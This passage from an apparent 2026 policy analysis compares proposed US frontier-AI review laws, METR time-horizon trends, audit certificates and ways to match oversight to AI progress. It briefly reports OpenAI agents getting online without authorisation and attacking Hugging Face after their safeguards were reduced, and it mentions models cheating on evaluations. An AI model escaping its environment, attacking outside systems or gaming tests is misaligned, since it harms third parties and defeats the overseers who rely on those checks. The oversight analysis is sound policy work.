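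A developer that volunteers for review can lose a month of sales to a rival that refuses. Rep. Josh Gottheimer doubted that cooperation would last unless the law required it. His office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* praised how companies had worked with the government after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, but added that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm".

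### One model, three routes

Imagine that a very large developer finishes a model on 1 March and plans to release it on 1 April. The model is unusually good at breaking into hospital computer systems, and the developer believes its filters will stop customers from using it that way.

Under the June order, the developer can offer the government access on 1 March. Officials might find a way past the filters and ask for a delay. If the developer disagrees, or never offered access, it can release the model as planned.

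Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer's IVO has already started its work. Suppose it decides on 10 March that the filters are inadequate and the risk is imminent.

1. The IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce by 13 March.
2. The Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time, and issues a provisional order on 15 March.
3. The developer can ask for a hearing by 25 March. The Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request.
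4. The provisional order lasts until 29 April at the latest. The Secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and which the Secretary can renew after making a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but must obey it unless the court suspends it.

Suppose instead that the IVO considers the risk serious but not imminent, and that it had approved the developer's precautions in an earlier report. It now has seven days, until 17 March, to send a correction. The developer then has 21 days, until 7 April, to send its response to the Under Secretary. It could have released the model six days before that deadline.

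If the developer hands the model over on 1 March under the American AI Security Act, the NSA has until 31 March to review it, or 30 April with an extension. If the NSA recommends better filters, the developer generally has to install them before release. If the NSA hasn't finished by the deadline, the developer can release the model with its original filters.

| | June order | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act |
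|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the release? | Nobody | The Secretary of Commerce | The NSA, through its recommendations |
| What is the test? | None that binds the developer | Imminent catastrophic risk | Dangerous cyber or weapons abilities |
| How long can it take? | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Up to 45 days, then 90 at a time | Up to 60 days, plus time for changes |
| What if officials do nothing? | Release | Release | Release |
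| Does it cover models that stay inside the company? | No | Yes | Apparently not |

The last row matters because a review before release would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, whereas an IVO with continuing access might have heard about the warnings in May. But the NSA's review would be better at catching a dangerous product, because the developer has to wait for the answer before releasing it.

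### Are there enough people to do the work?

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He is probably right about capacity today. METR placed six people at Anthropic and Apollo Research placed six at OpenAI, and both teams had narrower tasks than an IVO would. The FRONTIER Act allows for this lack of capacity by starting the duty to retain an IVO up to a year after the first IVO with room for a client gets its licence. If no suitable organisation applied, the duty would never begin.

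Guaranteed demand should attract more assessors, and the bill lets an IVO hire specialist subcontractors. But the independence rule could shrink the pool, because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the developers. There would be few applicants if the rule were strict, but a loose rule would undermine the licence.

Clearances matter most for weapons tests. Someone who tests whether a model can help build a radiological device needs to know which information is dangerous, and much of that is secret. An uncleared IVO couldn't see the June order's thresholds. But an IVO doesn't need a clearance to check whether a company's monitors work or whether staff respond properly to alarms. The two bills are therefore compatible, and Congress could give the weapons tests to the NSA and the examination of companies to IVOs.

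The government is also short of reviewers, and under the American AI Security Act's deadline, developers could release models before their reviews were finished. Suppose the NSA had two teams and each review took 60 days, so that they could complete about 12 reviews a year. If developers submitted 30 new or substantially modified models, 18 would reach customers without a finished review. But without a deadline, an overworked or hostile agency could block a harmless model indefinitely. A better compromise might let officials extend the deadline only if they had already found a specific danger.

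The FRONTIER Act would also keep the Commerce Department busy issuing licences, reading reports and, within 180 days, writing several sets of regulations. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. The FRONTIER Act doesn't authorise any such sum, and its fees on developers would fund only the register of large developers.

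### Would the rules protect the biggest companies?

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say its tiers prevent it from protecting the biggest companies against competition. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin said the bill focused on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and spared start-ups.

The thresholds support him. A company in the top tier has spent at least $10 billion over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. An IVO costing $50 million a year, an invented but generous figure, would be 1.5 per cent of that. A start-up below the threshold wouldn't have to pay for one. If anything, the bill favours newcomers too much, since it exempts lavishly funded companies that have no sales.

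A mandatory waiting period could favour incumbents more than the cost of audits does, because a 60-day delay hurts a young company with one product and limited cash much more than it hurts Google. Whether the American AI Security Act has this effect depends on which models the Commerce Department decides to cover.

### Would the United States fall behind China?

The objection to government review before release is that American developers would lose time to Chinese ones that face no such review. Some supporters of federal rules cite competition with China as a reason for them. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, says the United States shouldn't "regulate ourselves into falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Her argument supports replacing state laws with a federal one, but it doesn't show that the United States can adopt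 safety rules without falling behind. Gottheimer thinks the country can beat China and protect Americans at the same time.

A rule's effect on the technical race with China depends on what the rule delays. While the NSA reviewed a model, the developer would lose up to 60 days of sales, but it could presumably keep using the model internally and go on training the next one. The review would therefore have little effect on the race with China, and it would also do little to slow the race between American developers that worries Gan. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could stop research as well, so it would set the developer back further, but it would apply only to a model that officials considered an urgent danger.

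The FRONTIER Act might even help preserve an American lead, because a large developer's framework would have to cover how it protects its models from theft. Neither bill would restrain Chinese developers in China, though, and anyone can download a Chinese model once its developer has published it. Gottheimer's separate bill would keep Chinese models off government devices but wouldn't affect private users.

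### Who supports what

OpenAI backs parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed the compulsory audits on 15 September, the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment. This is a real change, since the audits would apply to OpenAI. But an audit costs little and doesn't delay a model's release, so we can infer little from the endorsement about whether OpenAI would accept a review that delayed a release.

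Fathom also welcomed the bill, as we would expect from the group that developed the IVO model. Fathom takes no money from frontier developers. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, called the bill a "positive step", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

Pre-emption caused most of the opposition to the June draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the Business Software Alliance and another technology trade group among the draft's supporters, while the consumer group Public Citizen and the trade union federation AFL-CIO were among the organisations that scrutinised the pre-emption clause. The co-chairs of a commission on AI led by House Democrats, which Gottheimer helped to found, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive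 dialogue".

President Trump is a larger obstacle to compulsory rules. His June order rejected licensing, and in September he opposed the industry leaders' call to slow down, although he was willing to sign the voluntary accord. But he has endorsed Obernolte several times, so he might have been more likely to sign a Republican version of the FRONTIER Act than most AI bills.

### Congress after the election

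In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. The November elections changed the outlook. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

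According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Her version would override only weaker state laws, so California could keep stricter rules. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. These changes would answer the main complaint about the June draft, but they would also remove much of what the bill offered to companies that wanted a single set of national rules, and the bill may lose some of their support.

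Other proposals would give the government a bigger role. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act, which PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarises. Developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, at least 21 days before release. The minimum fine would be $100,000 a day, which is small for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, or about $55 million a day. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes official hazard levels, like those for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs, with required safeguards for each level. Government agencies would publish the levels within six months, and independent examiners would work inside the developers. With official levels, IVOs would no longer have to decide how much protection is enough, which the FRONTIER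 Act largely leaves to their plans.

Democrats can pass a bill through the House by themselves, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed the bill and everyone voted, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. If no Democrat defected, 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives would have to vote to override.

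There is some basis for such a coalition. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and an NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres were a major concern for more than half of voters. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena's publication that developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits, and that Congress could move quickly on those. Those measures would also delay a release the least. Letting the government hold back a model has less industry support and would be harder to get past the president.

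## How fast rules and certificates can be revised, and how fast models change

The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency up to 60 days to review a new model, and a European certificate for a high-risk system can last four years. Whether those periods are short or long depends on how much AI changes during them. The best-known measure of this change comes from METR, which estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.

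### How quickly models improve

METR gives the same tasks to AI agents and to skilled people, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It times the people, then works out the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this "time horizon" measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

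*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the length of tasks AI models can complete, called their time horizon, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up since 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4 could do tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of about 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or a doubling every four to five months.

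METR published a harder set of tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

New models also arrive quickly. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November, OpenAI released new versions of two models, Astra and Sol, while users were already trying Google's new Gemini Neon, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. The public also sees progress late. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic had three internal models better than any it had released, and showed their scores to METR.

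All of these estimates are rough, because the best models have become too capable for the test to measure well. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a gap of about 15 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. In May METR began warning that any result above 16 hours was unreliable. The November tasks are much longer, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

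### Why task length doesn't measure danger

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer can score all of them, that none involves dealing with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. He concludes that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace workers or threaten people's survival. METR agrees that the tasks are unrealistic in these ways, and expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

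OpenAI's records of its own research show much less capable agents. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs a finished model. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data like these to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He adds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time has grown far more slowly than the chart would predict.

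Naam is probably right about the level, and about work that has to be reliable. But in October the agents completed 35 per cent of tasks lasting four to eight hours, a higher share than they managed in March on tasks half as long. At that lower standard of reliability, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months.

A model's danger depends partly on what the task is, who is using the model and what safeguards surround it, so even a perfect measure of task length wouldn't measure danger. One short answer that supplies the missing step for a weapon could do far more harm than a week of work on a company's accounts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous partly because OpenAI had reduced their safeguards. Doubling the time horizon might therefore add no risk, or it might take a model past a threshold that matters a great deal. The time horizon is more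 useful as a rough guide to how quickly a rule or test written for today's models goes out of date.

### Growth during a review, a rule and a standard

If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t/d* over *t* months.

| Period | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day review | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
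| 60-day review | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| One-year rule | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| Two-year standard | 64 times | 11 times |
| Four-year certificate | 4,096 times | 116 times |

Suppose a committee writes a standard when the best models can do 40-hour tasks. If task length doubles every four months, models could do 2,560-hour tasks two years later, which is more than a year of full-time work. If it doubles every seven months, the figure would be about 430 hours, or 11 working weeks. Nobody knows whether either trend will last that long, and the four-year figures are too extreme to take seriously as forecasts. But the difference between the two columns matters for policy. Models would change little during a 30-day review under either trend, but two years after a standard was written, they could do tasks six times as long under the faster trend as under the slower one.

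### Three clocks

People who say that regulation is too slow for AI often mean different things. They may be talking about changing the law, which takes a vote in a legislature; changing the test, which means rewriting the questions, attacks or pass marks that show whether a model complies with the law; or checking a new model, which means running the current test on it. These needn't happen at the same speed. A law that forbids releasing a model that would help terrorists make a toxin can stay the same for decades, but the test for it has to change whenever someone discovers a better way of getting past a model's defences.

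Oversight can look slower or faster than it is if we confuse the time needed to pass a law, update a test and complete a review. Officials can revise some of the AI Act's tests without amending the Act, so the long time it took to enter into force doesn't prove that European oversight must lag years behind. Reviewers who finish in 30 days may still learn little about the current model if their test is two years old.

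METR's work shows how long it takes to test a model and to examine a company when no legislature is involved. To measure one model's time horizon, METR runs it six times on each task, or about 1,000 runs in total. In theory this takes a day, but equipment fails, tasks need fixing, and people have to check whether the model cheated, so the process takes at least one to two weeks. After an update in May 2026, METR's results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models that had no measurement. Examining a company takes longer. METR's team of four spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, about as long as the interval between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

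METR took about ten months to revise the test each time. The first edition came out in March 2025, the next in January 2026 and the latest in November. METR (2026) admitted when it published the January edition that the test contained relatively few tasks the newest models couldn't do. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows nearly sixfold in ten months.

AI may speed up the writing of tests less than it speeds up AI development. Ball hoped that AI could write tests for private regulators. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train models well on work that a computer can score automatically, such as coding, but the quality of a test is much harder to score. If that difference persists, AI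 will help developers more than it helps the people who check them.

The table compares the first two clocks in the main cases.

| Case | From proposal to force | Time to revise the test or standard | Who can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No outside approval needed | About four to six weeks between versions in 2026 | Anthropic's board, after consulting its Trust |
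| White House accord | 17 days from Amodei's essay to signing, then two months to set deadlines | No set procedure | The administration and the companies |
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | 6 years 8 months (April 2021 to December 2027) | More than three years for the first standards | Europe's standards bodies, at the Commission's request |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 4 years 4 months (April 2021 to August 2025) | About a year to write the Code of Practice | Independent experts, with the Commission's acceptance |
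| California's SB 53 | Just over three months from signing | Whenever the developer likes | Each developer |
| California's SB 813 | Roughly two years from the 2025 bill to the first criteria | No fixed interval | Each verification organisation, if the state accepts its methods |
| FRONTIER Act | Not passed by early December 2026 | No fixed interval, but a licence depends on up-to-date methods | Licensed assessors, under Commerce Department rules |

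Developers' own rules are the quickest to revise. An independent body could also revise its tests quickly, but it would need the authority to change them and the staff to do it.

### Fixing the duty and delegating the test

A legislature can avoid most of the delay by putting only the required result into law and leaving the tests to specialists, as Hadfield and Clark propose for biological weapons. When researchers find a new kind of attack, the specialists can add it to the tests within weeks, without a vote in the legislature.

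The AI Act follows roughly this plan, but its standards are late, which shows that the delegate can become the bottleneck. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees financial auditors in the United States. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation and, they hope, innovate as fast as a private company, but the government would have the final say over its standards. That keeps a political check on engineers' decisions but makes standards slower to revise. If officials took six months to approve each standard and models' time horizon doubled every four months, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 during each approval.

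### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, lets manufacturers improve AI products without a new application each time. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024), the manufacturer includes a "predetermined change control plan" in its first application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make the changes described in it. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, says the plan should contain the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of the changes' impact.

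The maker of a program that detects strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it every three months on scans from newer machines. The plan requires each new version to find at least 95 per cent of the strokes in a fixed set of scans that are never used for training. It also includes an assessment of whether retraining could make the program worse for children. A version that passes the test can go to hospitals at once, but one that also looks for tumours needs a new application because the plan doesn't cover them.

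This shortens the check on each new version, but the FDA took 20 months to finalize its guidance on the plans. It published a draft in April 2023 and the final text in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). A quantity that doubles every four months would have grown 32-fold in that time.

Frontier developers could use such plans for routine updates. A regulator might let a developer improve a released chatbot's tone or speed, provided that the new version did no better on tests of weapons knowledge and refused just as many dangerous requests. The plans are poorly suited to new generations of models. The maker of a stroke program can describe the next version in advance because the program does only one task, but a frontier developer often discovers what a model can do only after training it.

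### Certificates that lapse when a model changes

Certificates usually have an expiry date, but for AI a change in the model matters more than time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true.

A certificate might state that it covers one version of a model, with certain filters switched on and no access to the internet. If the developer connected the model to the internet, the certificate would lapse until an assessor had examined the effect. The assessor would need to redo only the work that the change affects, so this could take much less time than the original audit. The AI Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but here an assessor would write the conditions in advance, which leaves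 the provider less room to decide later that a change was too small to count.

The conditions for cancelling a certificate have to be neither too strict nor too loose. If any change cancelled it, a developer that updated its model every week would need 52 reviews a year, but a team that took two weeks over each review could complete only 26. If only big changes counted, a developer could split one big change into ten small ones to avoid a review. Comparing each new version with the one the assessor examined, rather than with last week's version, would prevent this.

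### Continuous assessment

Most of Brundage's co-authors work at universities, research institutes or organisations that assess AI. Brundage runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which campaigns for audits, so the paper supports them, as you would expect. But it also usefully distinguishes between parts of a company that change at different speeds.

Auditors would periodically examine in depth what changes slowly, such as how a company makes decisions and whether staff feel able to report problems. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, including how a model responds to customers and whether anyone has altered its settings.

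In OpenAI's case, software checking for unauthorised connections might have alerted an auditor on 26 May, when an agent first got online. The alarm of 27 June could have triggered a review before the agents reached Hugging Face. This would have worked only if the auditor had access to internal tests, which Brundage and colleagues say auditors should have. Automatic monitoring can also catch only the kinds of change that somebody thought to look for.

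The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The first, which matches the best current practice, relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The second requires more access to confidential information and a broader look at the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any important deception by the company. Nobody can yet audit a company at the third or fourth level.

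Continuous assessment also needs access that a developer can't withdraw when it becomes inconvenient. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's access still depends on company policy.

### What happens when a deadline passes

Some standards will miss their deadlines, so a law that depends on them should say what happens then. When Europe's AI standards were late, the EU postponed the duties that depended on them. This benefited companies that wanted more time, and people from such companies do much of the work on standards committees. A law could instead make the duties start on time and use a simple temporary test until the standards were ready. Companies that disliked the test would then have a reason to help finish the standards.

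Reviews of individual models have the same problem. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline, which would reward the developer for answering questions slowly. Pausing the deadline while the developer owed information would prevent this. If a missed deadline blocked release instead, the agency would have little reason to hurry. A law could also set different defaults for different models. After a missed deadline, a model could be released if it scored no higher on dangerous abilities than one already on sale, but a model that scored higher than any before it would have to wait. This would leave reviewers more time for the models that most needed review, but it would depend on the scores being accurate.

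### The case against speed

Every revision gives companies another chance to weaken a rule. A large developer can send lawyers and engineers to each consultation, while a small charity may manage one a year. Quick changes also attract less attention from journalists and legislators. Anthropic was able to narrow its security standard in the same month it first applied it, partly because no outside body had to agree. A slow legislature delays the stricter rules some people want, but it also makes existing rules harder to weaken.

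Stable rules let companies plan and let assessors know which skills to hire for. A developer may design its safeguards months before a model is ready, and it will waste some of that work if the tests change in between. If test questions change every month, regulators can't easily tell whether a model improved or the test got easier. Keeping some old questions alongside the new ones would help, although developers learn to pass questions that stay in use for a long time.

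These objections apply more strongly to some revision schedules than to others. Companies mostly need duties and penalties to be predictable, and those can stay fixed while the tests change. Lobbying is harder to address, but one answer is to make tests quicker to strengthen than to weaken. An assessor could add a newly discovered attack immediately but would need public notice and outside approval to remove one. The FRONTIER Act does the reverse with its size thresholds, which officials could raise but only Congress could lower. A rule that was only ever tightened would also cause problems, because regulators sometimes ban things that turn out to be harmless.

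### Slowing development to the pace of oversight

The remaining option is to slow the models' progress. If overseers could cope with at most eightfold growth in models' time horizon during the life of a two-year standard, the time horizon would have to double every eight months instead of every four. That is only a little slower than the seven-month trend that Kwa and colleagues measured from 2019, so for this purpose the industry would have to return to roughly its earlier pace but wouldn't have to stop.

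Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, has called for a pause until alignment (making models reliably do what people intend) and security are much better. Speaking for himself and not for the company, he said there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people. Mother Jones describes such short timelines as an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away. If Christiano is right, a new law passed on the usual timetable would take effect too late, and only emergency powers or the companies' own restraint could help. If the danger is several years off, governments have time to build faster tests and train more assessors.

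A slowdown in AI development requires a measure of pace that companies can't easily manipulate. OpenAI has proposed tracking the perplexity of its models during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts, so it falls as the model improves. A single number is an advantage, but many recent gains in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. A limit on perplexity alone would still let developers speed up progress through reinforcement learning.

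Governments could instead tie the pace directly to oversight by barring a company from using a new model in its research until assessors have examined it. This would address a danger Rodriguez describes, that each model helps to build the next one sooner and leaves less time to find out whether it is safe. Suppose a developer needs 11 weeks to build each successor, and the examination takes another 11. If the developer could make no progress while it waited, each generation would take 22 weeks and development would run at half speed, turning a four-month doubling into an eight-month one. In practice it would keep working with its older models, so the effect would be smaller. The developer would also gain a strong reason to want more assessors, because faster examinations would shorten its wait. But a rival that didn't have to wait would gain 11 weeks in every generation, so a developer is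 unlikely to accept such a rule unless it binds the others too.
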